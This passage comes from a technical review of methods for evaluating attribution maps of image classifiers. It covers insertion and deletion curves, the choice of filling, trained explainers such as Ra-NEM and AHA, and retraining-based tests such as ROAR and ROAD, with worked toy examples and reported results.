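If both tests use the same filling, deleting from the top of a ranking produces the same pictures as inserting from the bottom. Wang and Wang prove this equivalence in general. In the table, for example, deleting in the order A, B, C gives the same 0.367 as inserting in the order C, B, A.

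If each wheel added 0.3 by itself, the outputs on the kept regions and on the removed regions would always sum to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the two AUCs of any order would also sum to 1. The order with the highest insertion AUC would then have the lowest deletion AUC. For the bicycle, the sums are instead 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. With one fixed filling, a sum that differs from the output on the image plus the output on the baseline is a sign of interaction. This check doesn't work with Petsiuk and colleagues' settings, because their two tests use different fillings.

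On real classifiers, the two tests can also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion rewards maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion rewards more spread-out ones. With a finer grid, the paper's own method did better on deletion (AUC fell from 0.097 to 0.090) but worse on insertion (AUC fell from 0.402 to 0.340).

Both tests use only the ranking of the scores, not their size. RISE, computed over all eight masks, would give the bicycle's regions 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. These scores aren't complete, and they make the frame look almost as important as a wheel. But they rank the regions in the same order as the Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so they get the same AUCs. Scores of 100, 99 and −5 would too. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes Magnitude Aligned Scoring to penalise such mismatches in size.

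Shapley values still often do well on these tests. On handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues found that insertion and deletion favoured explanations that removed features the same way the test did, and that Shapley-based explanations did best under both of the removal rules they compared. They put the Shapley result down to the curves covering feature sets of every size, as the Shapley value does.

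### The nesting condition

A ranking gives one set of regions of each size, and each set contains the one before. For the bicycle, the best single region to keep is the frame, with an output of 0.3, and the best pair is the two wheels, with 0.7. A ranking that starts with the frame can't have the two wheels as its top pair. Choosing the best set separately at each size would give an insertion AUC of 0.500, but no ranking can score above 0.433.

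Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state the condition that the bicycle breaks. Let T_n* be the set of n features that gives the highest output when we keep only those features. The condition, which they call monotonicity, is

$$T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^* \quad\text{for every } n$$

If it holds, the ranking with the highest insertion AUC gives the best set at every size. An additive classifier always satisfies it, because the best n regions are the n with the largest contributions. Interactions between regions can violate the condition, but they don't always. For example, if each wheel added 0.25 alone and the pair added a further 0.1, the best single region would be a wheel and the best pair would be the two wheels.

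Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is arguably unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who publishes a single map implicitly assumes it, since otherwise each set size would need its own map. A reader who takes the top n regions to be the best n does assume this. But a Shapley value of 0.3 is an average contribution, and is correct whether or not the best sets nest. The assumption comes from using the map to rank sets of regions, as the insertion test does.

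Using a single ranking may lose little in practice. Wang and Wang divided ImageNet photographs into 16 patches and searched all the sets of each size for the ones with the most extreme outputs. They then looked for a single good ranking, which can match those results exactly only if each best set contains the smaller ones. On a ResNet-18, the gap was almost negligible for both insertion and deletion, much smaller than the gap between 0.433 and 0.500 in the bicycle example. However, dividing each image into only 16 large patches may hide interactions between smaller parts.

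### Optimising the curves

Because the AUC depends only on the order, finding the best map means finding the best order. Wang and Wang prove that this is NP-hard for deletion, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their method, TRACE, looks for a good order by repeatedly swapping two patches and usually keeping the swaps that help. It optimises the difference between two sums of outputs, one from deleting the lowest-ranked patches first and one from deleting the highest-ranked first.

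With 49 patches on ResNet-18 and zero filling, TRACE reached a difference of 31.7, while Grad-CAM, the best of eight attribution methods, reached 16.2. When TRACE optimised logits instead of probabilities, its order scored 25.0 on probabilities, so the choice of output affects even a nearly optimal ranking. Deleting the least important patches first raised the output well above its value on the intact photograph.

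A separate search for every image is slow. Møller and colleagues instead train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce the map in one pass. It reads the classifier's internal representations and gives each pixel a score. The classifier itself doesn't change. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Draw a number k at random.
2. Keep the k highest-ranked pixels and fill the rest with zeros, blur or noise.
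3. Adjust Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the intact image.

Since every k is equally likely, the average output over many draws estimates the insertion AUC. Sorting makes training difficult because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, which gives no gradient. To address this, Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before sorting and uses a smooth approximation of the sort to compute gradients.

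Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. They report insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
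| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

Ra-NEM came first of nine methods on three networks, but fifth on VGG-16. It took about 0.004 seconds per map, compared with 12.8 for RISE. On ConvNeXt, it stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients when the insertion and deletion tests used the same filling, though its lead over RISE was 0.199 with zeros and only 0.063 with blur. Integrated Gradients ranked below RISE with every shared filling, but it ranks above RISE in the table, where the two tests use different fillings.

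The Ra-NEM paper treats insertion and deletion as equivalent because its formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. Petsiuk and colleagues remove the highest-ranked first, and a different method scores best on that test for the bicycle. Ra-NEM's training only rewards keeping the right pixels, but it also did well at finding pixels whose removal matters. On ResNet-50, the prediction changed after an average of 16.8% of pixels were set to zero, starting with those Ra-NEM ranked highest, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients.

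Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train on both curves at once. Their method, AHA, uses a large pretrained vision network to read the photograph and trains a smaller network on top of it to produce a map for a given class. The loss is a smooth version of the deletion AUC minus the insertion AUC. AHA can also refine a map by taking a few more training steps on the photograph it is explaining. These are results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred baselines:

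| Method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| MDA (optimises the metrics for each image) | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| TIS (removes sets of tokens) | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

Without refinement, AHA is slightly better than TIS on deletion but worse on insertion, so it needs refinement to beat TIS on both. Training the explainer took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, and each new classifier needs its own explainer.

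### When the measure becomes the target

Researchers already use these curves to decide which map is best. Møller and colleagues argue that if researchers accept that definition, optimising the curves directly is more principled than relying on heuristics that happen to score well. Wang and Wang add that the resulting map has a clear meaning, because masking the area it highlights changes the prediction and keeping that area preserves it. They say that a high score from most methods means only that a feature is "somewhat important".

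But the meaning of a ranking depends on which curve we optimise. The ranking with the best deletion AUC puts one of the bicycle's wheels last, below the frame, although erasing that wheel from the photograph lowers the score by 0.6 and erasing the frame lowers it by 0.2. Wang and Wang saw something similar on ImageNet. When they optimised only deletion from the top of the ranking, deleting the lowest-ranked patches first also made the score drop fast. They therefore recommend combining deletion from both ends, which for the bicycle selects A, B, C.

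Optimisation can also exploit weaknesses in the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could produce maps that target high-frequency artefacts, so they rank larger regions during training, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions are sensible, but they are not part of the AUC, and the need for them suggests that the best-scoring map may not be the one we want. Wang and Wang similarly found that their optimised maps became noisier as the patches got smaller.

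A high score is also weaker evidence for a method that was trained to get it. AHA's refinement steps optimise nearly the same quantity that the test measures, and on the same photograph. Schinagl and colleagues call insertion and deletion proxies with known shortcomings, and they also tried other measures. AHA beat MDA 0.555 to 0.498 on ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours, but lost 0.471 to 0.497 on Magnitude Aligned Scoring. Both measures still involve removing or adding pixels in order of score, so they are closely related to what AHA learned to optimise.

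A trained explainer may also learn which objects usually matter and stop depending on the classifier it is meant to explain. Unrefined AHA doesn't query the classifier at all when it makes a map. Schinagl and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a classifier on photographs of sunglasses that all contained a small white circle. In their example, an explainer trained on the original classifier highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle, which the new classifier used as a shortcut. The circle appeared gradually, and only once they refined the map by optimising the curves against the new classifier.

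Ra-NEM takes the classifier's internal representations as input. When Møller and colleagues randomised the classifiers' weights, the new maps had an average rank correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones. Randomising the weights scrambles that input, so we would expect the maps to change whether or not the original ones were right.

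## Telling lost evidence from an unfamiliar image

When the output falls during a deletion test, the classifier may have lost evidence for the class, or it may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. The curve has only one number per step, so it can't separate the two effects. Suppose that painting wheel A grey lowers the bicycle output from 0.9 to 0.3. Losing the wheel might account for the whole drop of 0.6, or it might account for 0.1 and the grey patch for the other 0.5. The test gives the same result in both cases, but the classifier depends heavily on the wheel only in the first.

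*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) lists this problem among the worst flaws of pixel flipping, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) still calls it a major concern for any test that doesn't retrain the classifier. It can make the tests useless for their basic purpose. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), tests with the usual fillings often fail to separate real attribution maps from random ones.

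### Rankings under eleven fillings

Picard, Boissin and colleagues measured how much the filling matters in *Back to the Baseline*, a paper dated June 2024 that appeared in December 2025. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and repeated the tests with 11 fillings:

| Kind of filling | Versions |
|---|---|
| One colour | Zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median |
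| Noise | Uniform, normal |
| Material from the same image | Its average colour, its pixels shuffled across the whole image, its pixels shuffled within a small area |
| Altered frequencies | Scrambled magnitudes or scrambled phases of the image's Fourier transform |

The ranking of the methods under deletion changed a great deal with the filling, so someone could look for a filling that favours a particular method. Insertion gave much steadier rankings over 14,000 explanations.

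Picard and colleagues don't count this steadiness in insertion's favour. At each step of both tests, they measured how far the altered picture x̃ was from the training data, using the network's own activations h:

$$d(\tilde{x}) = \min_{x' \in \text{training set}} \lVert h(\tilde{x}) - h(x') \rVert$$

By this measure, 80% of insertion's score came from off-distribution pictures, while most of deletion's score came from pictures close to the data. They attribute this to insertion starting far from the data, so that, whatever the filling, it favours the maps that bring the network back to familiar pictures in the fewest steps. On a vision transformer, with nine fillings and 6,000 explanations, the insertion rankings were slightly unstable too, and deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet.

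This comparison makes deletion look safer than it is. Much of the area under a deletion curve comes from the start, where the photograph is nearly intact and the classifier's output is almost the same for all maps. For the bicycle, the intact photograph contributes 0.15 to the deletion AUC of every ranking, which is half of the best possible AUC of 0.30. That half can't help us choose between rankings, because all the differences between them come from altered pictures.

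### Fillings disagree even for a linear model

Unfamiliar images are only one reason rankings depend on the filling. Picard and colleagues prove that the best map also changes with the filling for a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, which applies the same rule to every input, however unfamiliar.

If deletion sets pixel i to zero, the output falls by wᵢxᵢ. Removing the pixels with the largest wᵢxᵢ first gives the lowest deletion AUC, so the best map is the gradient multiplied by the input. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline rank the pixels in the same order. If deletion instead adds noise with mean m, the output changes by m·wᵢ on average, so the ranking should depend only on the gradient. The paper concludes that the best maps are then the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

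However, the proof contains a sign error. The noise in it lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each pixel by 0.5 on average. Raising a pixel with a positive weight also raises the output, so following the gradient's ranking produces the highest deletion AUC instead of the lowest. The gradient is optimal if the noise lowers the pixels on average. If the noise averages zero, the expected output never changes and all rankings tie. We can check this with f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the image (0.2, 0.9):

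| What deletion does to a pixel | Outputs, pixel 1 first | Outputs, pixel 2 first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 1.3, 0.9, 0 | 1.3, 0.4, 0 | Pixel 2 first, as gradient times input ranks them |
| Lowers it by 0.5 on average | 1.3, 0.3, −0.2 | 1.3, 0.8, −0.2 | Pixel 1 first, as the gradient ranks them |
| Raises it by 0.5 on average | 1.3, 2.3, 2.8 | 1.3, 1.8, 2.8 | Pixel 2 first, the reverse of the gradient's ranking |

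The main conclusion still holds after the correction, since the best ranking still depends on the filling. Setting a pixel to zero measures what its present value contributes, while shifting it by a fixed amount measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel. These are different quantities, and a user might reasonably want either. So a ranking that changes with the filling doesn't by itself show that the classifier responded badly to unfamiliar images.

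### A blank image for each network

Picard and colleagues want a filling that removes the information in a region without moving the picture far from the data. They measured removal by how far the logits fell as the filling spread over the image. The existing fillings that removed more information also moved the picture further from the data, and none did well on both counts.

Inpainting can keep the picture plausible, but it may put the evidence back. One example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it. The inpainting model then fills the hole with more snow to match the surroundings, so the output hardly changes and the correct map gets a bad score. In another example, a random mask and a structured one led to reconstructions with the same content, so two very different maps would get the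 same deletion score.

They propose making a separate blank image for each network. The method fixes how strongly each spatial frequency appears, using the average over the dataset, and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the shapes fall. It looks for the phases φ that bring the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \bigl\lVert h\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2$$

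Here r is the list of average magnitudes, and the inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image. If the activations reach zero, the logits equal the constants of the last layer, which don't depend on the image. The resulting pictures differ greatly between networks. In the experiments, this filling gave a better trade-off between removal and distance than the others.

Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible image. The distance measure also favours this filling. The distance from an image with zero activations to the training set equals the length of the shortest activation vector in that set, so a single training image with weak activations is enough to make the filling look familiar. The activations are near zero only when the filling covers the whole image. Partway through a test, the image is part photograph and part filling,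 and the search does not control how the network responds to that mixture. A better trade-off is not evidence that the filling ranks attribution methods more accurately.

### Subtracting one curve from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep the ordinary fillings and change the score. They remove superpixels in two orders, one starting with the most influential and the other with the least influential. With the same filling, the second order produces the same pictures as an insertion test. They open with an example in which three methods change places:

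| Filling | Removed first | Ranking of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Content from training images | Most influential | Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient |
| Content from training images | Least influential | Layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Inpainting by a diffusion model | Most influential | Layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
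| Inpainting by a diffusion model | Least influential | Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient |

Changing either the filling or the removal order changes the winner, and changing both restores the original ranking.

To compare fillings, Blücher and colleagues remove superpixels at random and average the output for the originally predicted class over the whole curve. They treat a high average as a sign that the network handles the altered pictures reliably. The typical spread in this average was 0.188 between fillings, 0.074 between numbers of superpixels, 0.055 between networks and 0.037 between superpixel shapes. Training also mattered. A ResNet-50 trained with elaborate image augmentation still confidently predicted the correct class when patches of mean colour covered much of the picture, while the standard ResNet-50 did not. But a high average can also mean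 that the filling left evidence in the picture, so this measure doesn't separate lost evidence from an unfamiliar image either.

Their new score, the symmetric relevance gain, is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC, like the DiffID score that Kim and colleagues used to test MA-GIG. In the bicycle example, it is 0.067 for the order A, B, C; zero for A, C, B; and −0.067 for C, A, B. As with DiffID, the subtraction cancels only the distortion that both curves share, so any effect of the holes' location or scatter would remain.

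Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings over 40 combinations of filling, superpixels and network, and say this resolves the disagreement. Picard and colleagues tested the same score with 10 fillings and 12 attribution methods and found it as unstable as insertion and deletion. They suspect that the earlier experiments did not include fillings that remove a lot of information.

The score can depend on how deleted pixels are filled, even for a linear model. For f = 2x₁ + x₂, the ranking that puts pixel 2 first scores 0.25 when deletion sets pixels to zero and −0.25 when it lowers them by 0.5. Unfamiliar images cause no part of this reversal, so cancelling their effect wouldn't prevent it.

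### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid making holes. The colour values in a stored image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and their test changes each one by 1 in whichever direction the gradient indicates will make the prediction worse. This is the weakest form of a standard adversarial attack, and it often changes the predicted class without any difference a person could see. The test then restores the original values, starting with the highest-scored, and records how fast the probability recovers, so a high AUC is good. Testers can skip images on which the attack fails, or repeat the gradient step to make it stronger. On a set of chest X-rays, repeating the step raised the attack's success rate from 95.8% to 100% without changing the ranking of the methods.

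They compared 14 attribution methods on five convolutional networks and three datasets, which gives 15 combinations. They also included two dummy maps, one with random scores and one from an edge detector. Neither uses the classifier, so a sound test should put them at the bottom. The table also gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for two identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged over pairs of combinations:

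| Test | Edge map second to last, out of 15 | Random map last, out of 15 | Kendall's τ | Steps on which the output moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 | 0.24 | 65% |
| Insertion into black | 4 | 11 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Insertion into blur | 12 | 12 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Restoring one-step changes | 15 | 15 | 0.47 | 97% |

Deletion even gave the random map a better average score than Grad-CAM, 0.302 against 0.310 (lower is better). The test with one-step changes clearly does best on the dummy maps, but it only slightly beats insertion into blur on Kendall's τ.

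SmoothGrad had the highest average AUC in the new test, 0.562, and the plain gradient came second with 0.544. Integrated Gradients scored 0.488 and the random map 0.281. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method available, but the test's design partly favours it. For changes this small, the effect of restoring a pixel is roughly proportional to the size of its partial derivative, so ranking pixels by gradient size is close to the best possible ranking. In the linear example, restoring x₁ has twice the effect of restoring x₂, however bright the pixels are. A method that measures how much a region contributes can therefore score badly on this test without being wrong.

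The 97% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nieradzik and colleagues treat a curve that keeps rising as a sign that the images stay close to the data, but a network responds almost linearly to tiny changes, so the curve would be smooth anyway. An ordinary insertion curve can also dip for a legitimate reason. For example, revealing a car next to the bicycle may lower the probability of "bicycle".

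They also point out that the attacked image has almost the same colour histogram as the photograph. But a histogram can't detect that the attack's noise matches the network's gradients at every pixel, which noise from a camera wouldn't do. The distance between activations would be a better check.

### High insertion scores by another route

Even when an altered picture gets the expected output, the network may have computed it differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025, revised 2026) optimises the insertion curve directly to show how different the computation can be. The paper's method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), replaces 90% of the photograph with a plain colour and adjusts a soft mask to raise the logit of the predicted class. It repeats this with 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% replaced, and each new mask has to keep everything the previous one kept. The attribution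 map is the average of the five masks.

They then check whether the score depends on the parts of the network that produced the original prediction:

1. On the intact photograph, disable channels in the network's last feature block one at a time. Always choose the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most, and stop when the probability has fallen to half its original value.
2. Run the insertion test with those channels disabled throughout.
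3. Divide the resulting AUC by the ordinary insertion AUC.

The result is the ratio ρ:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{AUC with the supporting channels disabled}}{\text{AUC with all channels working}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the insertion score hardly needs the channels that supported the original prediction. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | ρ |
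|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict version | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, looser version | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |

EQO has by far the highest insertion AUC and keeps 82% of it when the supporting channels are disabled. On VGG-16, it keeps 79%, leaving an AUC of roughly 0.58, which is higher than any standard method reached with all channels working. As a control, Zhang and McMillan disabled the same number of random channels on VGG-16, and ρ was at least 0.99 for every method. EQO also remained well above the other methods in tests with earlier layers or different stopping points.

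Another check starts from an all-black image. The tester runs EQO on it once for each class other than the one the network already predicts, and counts how often the network classifies the altered image as the requested class. The success rate was 97.1% on the ResNet and 94.7% on VGG-16. A black image contains no evidence for any of these classes, so the evidence has to come from the mask. The filling is the dataset's mean colour, so a soft mask can draw a pattern in shades between that colour and black.

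Their fix, ClipGrad, sets to zero any part of the backpropagated gradient that would push an activation further from its value on the intact photograph. The strict version does this in both directions, while the looser one only stops inactive units from becoming active. Both versions cut the success rate on the black image to 0.1% on the ResNet and brought ρ down to about the level of existing methods, but their insertion AUCs were still higher than those of all the standard methods.

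A high ρ doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because a map scores pixels, not channels. Suppose one channel responds to complete bicycles and another to wheels on their own. The bicycle channel supplies most of the evidence on the intact photograph, but the wheel channel supplies most of it when most of the picture is grey. Disabling the bicycle channel would leave the insertion score high, so ρ would be high even for a map that was right to rank the wheels first.

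A low ρ doesn't prove faithfulness either. Integrated Gradients has the lowest ρ in the table and also the lowest insertion AUC. The ρ check and the black-image check can also disagree. One variant of ClipGrad had an unremarkable ρ of 0.424 on VGG-16 but produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

Computing ρ also brings back the problem it was meant to address. It replaces a channel with a baseline of zero, which Zhang and McMillan acknowledge can create unnatural states inside the network. They rejected using the channel's mean instead because it could give ratios above 1. On a vision transformer, where they masked patch tokens instead of channels, EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly below the 0.467 and 0.462 of two established methods.

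EQO's deletion AUC is better evidence against its map. It was the worst of all the methods on the ResNet, so deleting pixels in EQO's order removes the evidence more slowly than deleting them in any other map's order. The high ρ mainly undermines the insertion score. If a map can reach an insertion AUC of 0.849 largely through channels that the original prediction didn't need, a high score doesn't by itself show that the prediction relied on the top-ranked pixels.

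### Checks to run alongside the curve

A tester can't remove the confound completely but can find out how serious it is. The simplest check is to repeat the test with several different kinds of filling, such as the mean colour, blur, shuffled pixels and noise. The tester should report the rankings for each filling separately, because averaging them would hide the disagreement. Adding an edge map to the usual random rankings takes little extra work. If either the edge map or a random ranking beats established methods under a particular filling, that filling is a poor choice for that classifier.

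Measuring the distance from the data takes more work. Before the test, the tester computes the nearest-neighbour distance d for a few hundred ordinary photographs that were not in the training set. These distances give a normal range, for example everything below their 95th percentile. The tester then computes d at every step of the curve and reports how much of the difference between two maps comes from steps inside that range. If nearly all of it comes from steps outside the range, the test has mostly compared responses to unfamiliar pictures.

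The comparison has to be with the nearest training image, not with the original photograph. Removing a bicycle from a picture should move it away from the original, but the result can still resemble other photographs of empty streets. A short distance doesn't guarantee that the image is familiar to the classifier, though, because the blank images with zero activations have a short distance almost by construction.

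The last check is to give the classifier an image made entirely of the filling. Deletion ends with this image and insertion starts from it, and ideally no class should stand out. When Picard and colleagues did this with eight fillings, their ResNet predicted a class with high confidence for some of them.

Such a prediction can distort the curve even if the filling triggers a class other than the one being explained. Suppose the only other class is "maze", the logit for "bicycle" stays at 5, and grey patches raise the logit for "maze" from 0 to 7. The probability of "bicycle" then falls from 0.99 to 0.12, although the classifier has lost no evidence for a bicycle. A tester who records both the logit and the probability will see that only the probability has changed.

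## Retraining the classifier on altered images

A tester can train a new classifier on images with missing pixels instead of measuring how far such images are from the original training data. The new classifier has been trained on thousands of grey patches, so if it still does badly, that is probably because the missing pixels contained evidence.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this test under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

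1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scored, with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in the map's favour.
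5. Repeat the training five times for each share, from 10% to 90%.
6. Do the same with a random ranking and with an edge detector.

The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets and train 2,700 networks to compare 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets by both removing and keeping the top-ranked pixels.

They justify the extra computation of retraining mainly with an experiment in which they removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images at random. The original ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered images reached 63.5%, so most of the drop without retraining did not come from lost information. They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless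 features were gone.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals) all did worse than random removal, on all three datasets and at every share of pixels removed. SmoothGrad was no better. Only two variants clearly beat random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

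Other researchers took this to mean that the methods were poor. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and noted that Integrated Gradients did poorly even though it satisfies axioms such as completeness. But the test itself can also cause a bad ROAR result, and later work has found several ways this happens.

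### The shape of the mask

Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR replaces the object with a flat patch. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the patch. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the map gets a bad score even though it highlighted the correct region.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give this example and analyse the leak using mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one thing tells us about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

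$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a new network can reach. On the right, the first term is the information the surviving pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the masked pixels are filled with one flat colour, the altered image shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

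The second term can be very large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The leak raises accuracy in both removal orders, so it hurts a map's score when the top pixels are removed first, where low accuracy is good, and helps it when the bottom pixels are removed first, where high accuracy is good. Of the four methods Rong and colleagues compared, smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked worst in the first order and best in the second. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.01.

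Rong and colleagues hide the mask with noisy linear imputation, which sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The weights are 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the algorithm solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages. With this imputation, the correlation between the two removal orders rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 for removal from the top and 0.94 for removal from the bottom, and Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

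Agreement between tests doesn't prove that either is right, and the two removal orders shouldn't always agree. The bicycle has different best orders for insertion and deletion because its wheels interact, and no method of filling in the missing pixels would change that. Rong and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect agreement might not be desirable. Their filling works best when the missing pixels are scattered. If a map removes a whole wheel, filling the gap by averaging from its edges leaves a smooth patch, which a network could easily recognise.

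### Smoothing a map without consulting the model

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tried to improve maps by processing that had no access to the classifier or the image. They either blurred the finished map slightly or replaced each score with the highest score nearby. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, neither step can add information about the classifier. They tested nine kinds of map on three datasets, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, for a total of 81 comparisons:

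| Test | Replacing with the highest nearby score improved the result | Blurring improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported the same effect on a smaller scale. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

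Song and colleagues also prove that a map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of pixel 1. Depending on the model, the map gives a score of 2 to one pixel and 1 to the other. The processing replaces both scores with their sum, then subtracts a little from pixel 2's score. This produces the same map for every model, with pixel 1 always ranked first. ROAR therefore removes pixel 1, and with it all the image's information about the label, so the map gets a perfect score.

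Blurring might still improve a map. If each score is the right value plus random noise, averaging neighbours removes some of the noise and brings the ranking closer to the correct one without adding information. An improvement after blurring therefore doesn't prove that ROAR is at fault. Their comparison of two random rankings is stronger evidence, since a random ranking contains no correct values for blurring to recover. On photographs of birds, removing half of each image as scattered pixels left an accuracy of 71%, while removing half as one rectangle left 28%. With 90% removed, the accuracies were 62% and 5%.

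Much of the difference between methods may come from this effect. Song and colleagues measured each mask's roughness by its total variation, the amount of change between neighbouring pixels. In a linear fit, roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. They recommend reporting total variation next to any ROAR score.

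### Redundant pixels

The 63.5% accuracy with nine-tenths of the pixels missing shows how much of the information in a photograph is repeated elsewhere in it. A new network can use this repeated information whether or not the original network did.

The classifier f = x₁ uses only the first of the two pixels that are always equal, so the correct map ranks pixel 1 first. After pixel 1 is removed, a new network predicts the label from pixel 2 and loses no accuracy, so the correct map looks worthless at that stage. Hooker and colleagues knew of this limitation and suggested testing at several removal levels, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. Here accuracy does fall once both pixels are gone, but a map that wrongly ranks pixel 2 first produces the same curve.

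### Pixels with negative scores

ROAR removes pixels in order from highest to lowest score, so those with strongly negative scores stay in the image longest. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai and colleagues show how these pixels can reveal the class, and call this the sign issue.

Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 photographs each. Handlebar mirrors appear in 90 photographs of motorbikes, 40 of bicycles and none of anything else, so a mirror is mainly evidence for "motorbike". ROAR removes the mirror from the motorbike photographs, where it gets a high score, but leaves it in the bicycle photographs, where its score is negative. In the original data, 31% of the photographs with a visible mirror showed bicycles, but in the altered data all of them do. The new network can therefore recognise 40 of the bicycles by their mirrors, which worsens the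 map's ROAR score.

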